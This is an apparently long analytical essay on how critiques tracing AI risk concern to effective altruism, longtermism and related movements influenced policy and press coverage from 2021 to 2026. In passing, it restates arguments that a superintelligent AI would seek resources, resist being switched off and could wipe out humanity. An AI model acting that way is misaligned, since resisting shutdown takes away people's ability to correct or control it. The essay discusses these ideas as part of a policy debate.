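# How critiques of the ideological origins of AI risk concern shaped policy, 2021–2026

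## The movements, their critics and how influence on policy can be tested

AI risk concern is the worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including loss of human control or human extinction. Since about 2021, critics have argued that this worry comes from a few movements, and that governments and the public should take those origins into account when judging it. The movements are mainly effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, along with the rationalist community, which overlaps with all three. An origins critique is an argument for judging AI risk concern by the movements, beliefs or donors it comes from. Scholars made such arguments early, and by September 2026 senior officials of the Trump administration were making them too. Governments have limited staff and attention, so an argument that discredits one risk could lead them to give others higher priority. It is hard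 to establish whether this has happened, because elections, lobbying and AI itself were changing policy over the same years.

### The movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) recounts that he and sixteen others chose the name in December 2011 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. He defines EA as a project rather than a moral doctrine. The project is to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, counting everyone's wellbeing equally as a first approximation, and to act on the answer. Early causes included malaria nets and the welfare of caged hens. The movement's way of choosing causes led it to AI. Its largest funder of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November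 2025), ranks causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A danger that might kill everyone and that hardly anyone works on ranks high on the first two, even if nobody is sure how to reduce it.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a more demanding version, on which impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. To make the case for AI work, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would cut that risk by 1%, an absolute reduction of one in 100,000. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the most cautious of their three estimates, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives saved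 by spending the same amount on malaria nets.

If only people alive now count, one in 100,000 of eight billion is 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with nets. A donor who ignored the future would therefore still buy nets, at least on these deliberately low guesses. But $12,500 is far less than rich governments routinely spend to prevent a death. Longtermism therefore matters much more to the argument that philanthropists should put AI first than to the argument that governments should address it at all.

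The rationalist community grew around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members study probability and cognitive bias, hoping to form more accurate beliefs and act on them better, and the danger from a superintelligent machine has always been one of their main interests. Yudkowsky had founded a research institute in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which later focused on that danger.

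Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. It is connected to AI through the idea of a technological singularity, the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. The word "Singularitarian" came from the Extropians, a transhumanist circle, and came to mean someone who thinks the singularity is likely, and desirable if people guide it prudently. Yudkowsky's institute was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, but by 2023–2024 it had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction. Critics who trace AI risk concern to transhumanism are therefore right about the lineage, though the beliefs of the people involved changed considerably over time.

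Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival from 2005 to 2024, shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism before these circles had large budgets. The money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell started Open Philanthropy as a partnership, which became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill called it the only major foundation with such a focus and put its spending on the subject below $30 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026.

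Recruitment mattered as much. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes how the field formed through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Some recruits went to AI companies. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites *Time*'s finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism (EA). The company's two leading founders have never identified as effective altruists. Labels have become a poor guide to who has EA ties, because many who once called themselves effective altruists now identify only as people working on AI safety, according to *The Soul of EA Is in Trouble*, which laments the change.

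### Two research communities

Present harms are damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and fraud. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that people who study these harms should belong to the field of AI safety. They find that researchers and organisations often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalises work on bias, misinformation and privacy. This narrower use of the term also affects whom governments invite when they want an expert on AI safety.

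AI safety researchers tend to see a failure as a badly specified objective and look for technical means of control. Researchers in AI ethics, the usual name for the study of present harms, tend to see a social system that reproduces old inequalities, and they ask whose values the objective served in the first place. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one field, while 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. These figures depend on sorting papers by keyword, and about half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the separation is sharper between specialists than across the two fields as a whole.

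The two fields are separate, but their papers are rarely hostile to each other. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model classify 3,536 ethics and safety papers by how they treat the other field, and checked some of the classifications by hand. They found that 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other field. Only 32 papers set out to discredit it (1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers). The quarrel that officials may have heard about took place largely outside conference papers, in essays and newspapers and on social media.

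### Four claims that critics run together

Critics commonly combine four claims that each need separate evidence: that AI risk concern has suspect ideological origins, that a few donors fund it, that it distracts from present harms, and that it benefits the companies already in the lead.

The claim about origins is historical, and much of it is true. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, note that the focus on existential risk is particularly connected with rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. But the idea that AI poses such a risk is older than all three movements. Greaves and MacAskill trace it to the computer pioneers Alan Turing, in 1951, and I. J. Good, in 1966. Even if the claim were fully proven, it would explain why the field favours certain scenarios and words and how certain people came to work in it, but not whether advanced AI is dangerous.

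The claim about money is that a field that depends on one donor may neglect questions that don't interest the donor, and that its members may hesitate to challenge the donor's assumptions. If this is true, a government has reason to ask its advisers who funds them and to seek out work with other backing. Such work exists, and according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Coefficient Giving's budget has grown about sixfold since 2024, however, which may have put philanthropy ahead again.

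The distraction argument is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller set out the reasoning that talent, funding and attention are finite, so justice for people whom AI already harms has to wait until speculative dangers have passed. Testing this causal claim requires comparing what happened with what the same legislators and reporters would have done if they hadn't spent time on catastrophe. They might have turned to biased hiring software, or to something unrelated to AI. Proof of distraction would be a reason to set resources aside for present harms. The risk of catastrophe could still be large, in which case choosing between the two would be painful.

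Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by a company or industry to serve its own interests. For instance, a licence to train large models might cost a rich company little but prevent a start-up from training them. Newspapers raised the suspicion of capture in May 2023, when leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. To test for capture, researchers can examine the text of a proposed rule and the record of who lobbied for it. Proof of capture would be a reason to oppose the rule, or to oppose letting those companies draft it. It would be little evidence about the danger itself, because a rule can protect established companies from competition while also protecting the public, as the approval of new drugs arguably does.

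None of the four follows from the others. For example, a chief executive with no ties to effective altruism can exploit fear of AI, and an effective altruist can campaign for a law that every large AI company opposes.

### When a source bears on credibility

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for a familiar form of it, in which people assume that someone is wrong and explain how they came to be so silly, without first showing that they are wrong. Accepting a claim because of its source is the same mistake, so tracing a claim to Turing rather than Yudkowsky does not prove it.

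The source of a claim matters when readers have to take it on trust, as they do with some parts of the case for AI risk. Other parts can be checked by anyone. Greaves and MacAskill repeat the argument that a superintelligent system would seek resources and resist threats to its survival in order to achieve its aims, and a reader can look for flaws in that reasoning without knowing who first proposed it. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% figure requires more trust, because they concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists and rely on expert judgement, which they put at 1–10%. It is therefore fair to ask who the experts are. If they all learned from the same teachers and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar worry about researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities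 and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

Greaves and MacAskill report that participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 5%, and they acknowledge that people who choose such work probably tend to give high estimates. A separate survey of 352 AI researchers, where that selection should be weak or absent, provides a partial check, and its median was also 5%. The match makes it harder to dismiss the figure as the product of one subculture, but the figure may still be inaccurate because people who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at forecasting.

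Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned in 2025 that tying AI safety to predictions of existential risk could lead people who reject those predictions to resist safety measures. If they are right, a critique of the ideological origins of AI risk concern may change policy even if its argument is weak.

### Three groups of critics

Scholars who study AI's present harms want more regulation of existing systems. Two of them, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements.

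Investors and officials who want less regulation give much the same account of where AI risk concern came from, but for the opposite purpose. The Trump adviser David Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", using a hostile label for people who think AI may cause a catastrophe. Scribner reports that he argues organisations linked to effective altruism are pushing for rules that could handicap the United States against its competitors.

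Religious and populist conservatives aim their criticism at the people who build AI. They object to transhumanism as an ambition to remake or surpass human beings, and they want these developers restrained.

The groups disagree about facts as well as aims. Scholars of present harms often suspect that AI risk concern helps the largest companies, while Sacks thinks it hurts American industry. Both could be right about the same rule if it burdened every firm but burdened small ones most. But a government that dropped its tests for catastrophic risk and regulated nothing in their place would please Sacks and give the scholars nothing they had asked for, so it would be meaningless to say that "the critics" had won without saying which ones.

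### Four checks

Policy uptake means that an argument, or the ranking of risks it favours, appears in hearings, official documents or law. Four checks help to distinguish uptake from coincidence, and influence from a mere mention.

- Trace: did officials use the critique? A quotation in a hearing or a memo counts. Staff may absorb an argument without citing it, so a missing trace does not rule influence out, but it leaves nobody able to show it.
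- Timing: did priorities change afterwards? The date of the first draft matters more than the date of signature.
- Direction: was the change what the critics wanted? The answer may differ for each group.
- Rivals: do elections, lobbying, geopolitics or new AI capabilities explain the change better?

In an invented example, a government plans a laboratory to test advanced models for catastrophic risks. In a March essay, a scholar traces the plan to a foundation with ties to effective altruism and calls instead for rules on software used in hiring. In June a committee chair reads from the essay at a hearing. The opposition wins an election in September, and in October the new government cancels the laboratory without proposing any rules on hiring software.

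The chair's reading of the essay is some evidence of influence, and the timing fits. The outcome is at best half of what the scholar wanted, because attention disappeared instead of moving to hiring software. But in January, two months before the essay appeared, the winning party had promised to abolish the laboratory and save the money. The election explains the outcome, and the essay gave the chair a line to quote. If the new government had kept the laboratory and moved half its staff to work on hiring software, with a memo that cited the essay and no earlier promise to make the change, the scholar would have a strong claim to have changed its priorities.

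## The TESCREAL paper and its reception among scholars

Émile Torres spent ten years inside the movements they now criticise, and much of their work there was on AI safety. In 2021, in essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*, Torres argued that longtermism is dangerous because it can excuse great harm to living people for the sake of an immense future population. Nick Bostrom, for example, estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, according to Globaia's digest of Torres's later work. With that many lives at stake, a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs the certain deaths of many people alive today. Torres's remedy at the time was "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", a call Brennan quotes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply from June 2024.

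Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), applied the criticism specifically to AI. In a 2022 essay for *Wired*, she accused effective altruists of promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for the magazine. The acronym was in use by spring 2023. Their full argument, "The TESCREAL bundle", appeared on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*.

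The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, wanted to publish papers about power that computer science venues had been reluctant to take. They described the process in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers generalised too much about people. Metcalf thought this complaint was unfair to empirical work, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers instead. Critics have since made much the same complaint about the TESCREAL paper.

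### From eugenics to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task, though *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the term has no agreed definition. Gebru and Torres ask why the field treats building it as an obvious goal. In their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. If so, the attempt to build one needs explaining. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres look for the explanation in ideology, drawing on leading figures' own writings, investigative reporting about money and histories of eugenics.

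"The TESCREAL Bundle" traces a line of descent from Francis Galton in Victorian Britain. First-wave eugenicists encouraged births among people with traits they prized and tried to prevent births among people they judged unfit. A second wave came in the 1990s, when biotechnology seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. In this account, transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Extropians, libertarian transhumanists who believed that intelligence and lifespan could grow without limit, founded an institute in 1988, and both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were active among them in the 1990s. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, also wrote a manifesto for modern cosmism, the hope that our descendants will spread through the universe and re-engineer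 it. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism came later, partly through the same people.

Descent alone would tell a reader little about the present, so Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survive. Globaia lists some of their evidence:

- messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list that ranked races by intelligence;
- a 2002 paper in which Bostrom counted "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among existential risks;
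- a metric that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people, which deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120.

This is real evidence about particular people and one organisation. It doesn't show how common such attitudes are among the thousands of people who now work on AI safety, many of whom were children when the Extropians were corresponding.

Gebru and Torres also cite the funders of the TESCREAL bundle, naming billionaires and former billionaires such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Marc Andreessen. In Jaiswal's account, these funders have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Grants for AI safety were far too small to account for that total, so it makes sense only if it also covers spending on other causes or on building AI. Some of the people named are on opposite sides of the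 debate over regulation.

Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains what most companies do, but at most half of what AI companies do. Torres said that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a long history in these circles and co-founded DeepMind because they expected superintelligence to be a turning point in history. Google later bought the company, hoping for profit. Torres thinks that without the ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". This goes too far, because the ambition to build human-level AI is as old as the field. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), itself critical of the goal, cites John McCarthy and colleagues for that ambition in 1955, two years before Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism". The movements can still explain why certain founders started certain companies when they did.

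### The harms and the proposed alternative

Gebru and Torres attribute four kinds of harm to the race for AGI. Companies build systems that are unsafe because they have no defined scope. The systems consume enormous resources, and the environmental damage falls hardest on marginalised groups. Describing software as if it were human lets companies escape responsibility for exploiting workers and deceiving users. By presenting AGI as a safety problem, companies can call themselves safety organisations while they release unsafe products and gather power.

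Only the last of these harms depends much on beliefs about the far future. A firm with no interest in transhumanism would still cause the other three if it sold a general chatbot because customers would pay for it. A regulator who wanted to reduce those three would need to change what firms may build and sell, whatever their founders believe.

The paper's alternative is to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Burrell's example is a system that only diagnoses disease. A hospital could compare such a system with its doctors, on patients like theirs, and reject it if it did worse. Nobody can draw up a similar test for a chatbot that people may ask about anything. Evaluators can still test whether a general model helps with a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, but a good result on one task does not show that the model is safe for others. An official could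 accept this argument without knowing anything about the history of eugenics. The proposal is also much narrower than Torres's 2021 demand, because it does not restrict most technology.

The paper's target is thus the race to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page presenting the paper, opens with the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe also oppose the race. Torres supports a moratorium that might be permanent, and Yudkowsky, one of the critique's chief targets, wants an indefinite pause in AI research, so the two are close on the most urgent question.

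Torres answers that the resemblance is superficial. They told Hendrix that even the most extreme "doomers" want AGI as soon as it can be made safe, because they expect it to bring immortality and space settlement, and that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get founded and funded. They also warned policymakers about longtermist vocabulary. Longtermists often define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, which could include a failure to become posthuman, and they may count posthuman descendants as part of humanity. Our species could then disappear without it counting as human extinction.

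The warning is useful to anyone reading Bostrom, but it matters less for the fear that an uncontrolled AI would kill everybody, because that would be extinction by any definition. Legislators can vote on whether to begin a moratorium without settling the difference over ultimate aims. That difference would matter when the moratorium came up for renewal, because someone who wants safe AGI would lift it once the technical problem was solved, and Torres might not.

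### Replies, and what the authors answer

Critics of the paper object first to its grouping of different ideologies into one bundle. Brennan points to Yudkowsky and Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres place in the same movement. Yudkowsky thinks we cannot yet build an AGI that won't wipe us out, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. An effective altruist may accept the case for worrying about AI while rejecting transhumanism. David Wood, in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, compares the acronym to the stereotype that all Scots are mean with money. *Unsocial Intelligence* warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

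"The TESCREAL Bundle" concedes that many people working on AGI do not hold these views or don't know how close they are to them, but maintains that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. Torres has friends or contacts at DeepMind who are critical of the whole outlook. Torres has also written that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Brennan partly agrees, arguing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars, and that an outsider who doesn't know this will find their quarrel baffling. But the two men want opposite things when a government has to decide whether to restrain AI companies, so knowing that someone belongs to the bundle is almost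 no help in predicting what they will ask a legislature to do.

A second reply is that shared ancestry does not refute a claim, and that thinking it does is the genetic fallacy. Gebru and Torres would say that their case also rests on attitudes that persist. If they are right about those attitudes, that is a good reason not to let the people who hold them decide alone how AI treats the groups they look down on, but it has no bearing on whether a highly capable system would resist being switched off.

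Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who reorganise their lives around AI risk generally expect powerful AI within decades and think the danger is substantial. Philosophers who debate one-in-a-billion chances of saving the future mostly treat them as paradoxes to resolve. Caring about the far future also doesn't automatically make climate change a lower priority. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan suggests that a longtermist who saw no larger danger would then have reason to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for this because they think AI and engineered pandemics are more dangerous.

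Brennan slightly overstates the case in concluding that the philosophy hardly matters. At the very low risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume, a donor's choice between buying malaria nets and funding work on AI depends on that philosophy. If the risk is 10% within thirty years, everyone has reason to worry about AI, whether or not they are longtermists, and the dispute is over whether the 10% estimate is right.

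The third reply is that many of the people who worry belong to none of the seven movements. The signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk, listed by the Center for AI Safety, include Bill Gates and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose careers were in mainstream machine learning. Gebru had already addressed Bengio's case. When he wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom, she tweeted that he had decided to align himself fully with the bundle, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). Her answer treats agreement with an argument as proof of membership. By that rule, any outsider who came to share the worry would become an insider, so the claim that the worry belongs to the movements would be true by definition.

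### How the AI safety community built its field

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper, but its argument depends less on intellectual ancestry. It examines how the AI safety community recruits and spreads its ideas. Ahmed and her colleagues began the study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was going into AI safety. Ahmed told Hendrix she wanted to know how a small, close-knit group was reaching people outside it.

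Some academics became involved through grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. The professors regarded the money as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the project behind it. Other people became involved through friendship. Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. She and her colleagues also saw members of web forums advise one another to play down a project's connection with effective altruism. Ahmed sees this reticence as a reason to have a word like TESCREAL, because outsiders can't discuss these links if nobody names them.

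Her observations support a demand for the kind of disclosure people now expect when a tobacco company pays for research. They also weaken any inference from funding to belief. A professor who took the money for a free semester may have spread the movement's influence without sharing any of its doctrines, and a list of grant recipients does not distinguish such a professor from a believer.

### Three narratives of AI risk

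Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, split the TESCREAL bundle in two, treating accelerationists and people who fear extinction as separate groups. They compare both with critical scholars of present harms, using one text for each group: Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a problem statement by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and DAIR's research philosophy. They read each text for its vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to technology, and how much room it leaves people to change course.

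The institute expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe humanity out, and it calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development. Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, and he treats regulators as obstacles. DAIR's researchers want technology that serves marginalised communities, and they defend the right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it. The institute and DAIR therefore both want governments or communities to be able to stop a technology, which sets the institute against Andreessen even though the TESCREAL label covers both.

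Oldenburg and Papyshev object to all three narratives because they think each treats the future of AI as more or less settled and so narrows the choices governments consider. They recommend a more pragmatic approach. Their charge of fatalism fits DAIR poorly because, by their own account, its researchers see AI as something people can reshape or reject. Because the comparison uses only one text for each group, it can show how the positions differ but not how any of them affected policy.

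One claim about influence is that critical scholarship informed the EU's AI Act, with its focus on present harms. Older work on algorithmic discrimination may have done so, but the TESCREAL paper could not have shaped the Act's original design, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, three years before the paper came out.

### Who took up the argument

Scholars have both used the paper and criticised it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres, and on Ahmed and colleagues, to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to save does not include Black and marginalised people. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* cites both papers among works that question the scientific standing of claims about AGI and the motives behind them. Before the paper was published, *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reported that some ethics researchers were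 using the acronym to deny the moral and intellectual legitimacy of research on aligning AI with human intentions. Brennan mentions that the idea was also endorsed in *Scientific American* and the *Financial Times*.

Torres and Ahmed also hoped to reach people in government. When Hendrix asked them in May 2024 what they would tell policymakers, Torres wanted policymakers to understand the ideologies behind talk of existential risk. Ahmed made a version of the distraction argument, urging them to spend their limited time on problems with testable solutions.

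Policymakers had already made several of the main decisions by the time the TESCREAL paper was published. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain had held the first AI summit that November, and the European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March 2024. The paper came too late to affect any of these, though the essays and the acronym could have reached officials earlier. Showing that they did would require a reference in a parliamentary report, testimony or a consultation response, not just academic citations. Whether the paper has any such references remains an open question.

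## The 2023 open letters, the press and the claim of distraction

The critique reached newspaper readers in spring 2023, a year before the TESCREAL paper came out, in a dispute over an open letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, though the headlines focused on Elon Musk's.

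The letter asked whether we should let machines flood public debate with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. As evidence that such systems could pose profound risks, it cited a list of research that began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not welcome the citation. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, published on 31 March, they agreed with some of the institute's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does today, and they associated the institute with a future of enhanced posthumans,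 space colonies and trillions of digital people. They also objected to a footnote that gave eugenics as one example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, replying that eugenics has done real harm from the nineteenth century to the present.

Gebru and her co-authors wanted a different kind of regulation, which would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted gig workers, artists, migrants and the people who filter disturbing content to have a say in the rules.

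The critics' charge that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" was too strong, since it raised questions about propaganda and jobs and called for liability when AI causes harm. But it left out the first harms on the critics' list, the exploitation of workers and the taking of other people's data.

### What reporters kept and what they dropped

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that critics accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of racist and sexist bias. It also reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, correcting an earlier version that had called it the primary donor. The article did not discuss longtermism, posthumans or eugenics. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who had replied, told Reuters that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI" (the institute). The institute's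 president, Max Tegmark, answered that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher on the institute's list, didn't clearly belong to either camp. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI already in use can make other existential risks worse. She complained to Reuters about the citation and said that AI could influence decisions about climate change or nuclear war long before it reached human-level intelligence. If she is right, some work on present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe, and a government need not always choose between the two.

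Other outlets emphasized different points. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation contributed about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* had "fearmongering" in its headline, so a conservative-leaning audience saw the word as a rebuke from scholars who in fact wanted more regulation. The technology blog Techdirt reprinted the sentence about longtermism. A few articles can't establish a pattern for the whole press, but in these the money and the present harms got more coverage than the philosophy, perhaps because a reporter can briefly explain who paid for a campaign.

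The second letter was the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) began "Top AI Scientists Warn", and its first paragraph named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio ahead of the company heads. Roose's *New York Times* report, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), instead began with industry leaders warning about technology they were building themselves. Both descriptions were accurate, but Roose's was more likely to make a reader wonder what the industry stood to gain. The center's release also called it crucial to deal with the harm AI was already doing, which the statement itself did not mention.

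A month later, *Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* backed the distraction argument. The editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also thought it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, told them that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors wanted Britain to invite people who study AI's harms to its coming summit. They did not mention effective altruism or longtermism, so *Nature*'s readers saw the claims about distraction and industry influence without the claim about ideological origins.

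In one reply, *Nature and the Machines*, the philosopher Huw Price and his colleague Connelly (2023) described such critics as wanting to push existential risk "aside, or into the distant future". Brauner and Chan (2023) took a conciliatory line in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* that August, arguing that doomsday risks are no reason to stop talking about present harms.

Newspaper features covered the movements themselves at greater length. A week after the editorial, the *Washington Post* ran a piece on how elite universities like Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". According to *Big bang, low bar*, Price's later essay, the *Post* called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture, and quoted critics who found the claims closer to religion than to research. A national newspaper had now published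 a critique of the concern's origins, and *Politico*'s reporting on EA-funded policy staff soon brought the subject closer to Congress.

In April 2024 a group of bioethicists combined the two lines of criticism. They argued in BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that "doomsayers" often draw on effective altruism and longtermism, and that their message "sells too well", making privacy and bias look trivial compared with annihilation. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about the group's journal article, partly blamed the reporters who invite such predictions.

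### The distraction argument as premises and a conclusion

Most of these writers asserted that distraction happens without spelling out how. Hanna and Bender were more explicit in Scientific American in 2023, arguing that company laboratories publish "pseudoscientific research reports" which direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected claims of this sort from the media and arranged them as a formal argument:

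- Premise 1: Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation. Companies frame public discussion around future risks. Politicians aim their legislation at future AI.
- Premise 2: If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harm AI does today.
- Conclusion: Talk of existential risk distracts from addressing the harm AI does today.

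The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer, but readers can check their reasoning.

Critics of the distraction claim accept that funding for generative AI soared, rising nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and also made more people worry about AI. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have dominated policy discussions in other industries too, and in tobacco and energy they usually did so by playing down dangers.

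Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies steer the public towards future risks. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate and biased images, the chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that its contracts deterred staff from warning regulators about safety, a policy that would make little sense if the company wanted officials to focus on catastrophic risk. Among politicians, the governor of California signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

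They reject the second premise because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. A warning about a very large danger can draw people to a subject and lead them to notice its smaller dangers. They do allow for some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

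Their case is convincing on investment but weaker on institutions. They rely on a 2023 analysis which found that online searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that ethics organisations were still receiving funds. But ChatGPT raised interest in almost everything about AI, and a topic can gain readers while its share of attention shrinks. Search trends can't show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings.

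They also accept that Britain's 2023 summit emphasised existential risk, but consider this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. The comparison works only if existential risk is as central to an AI summit as warming is to a climate summit, which the critics dispute. A climate summit is about warming by definition, but governments meeting to discuss AI could have chosen facial recognition or labour conditions, which also cross borders.

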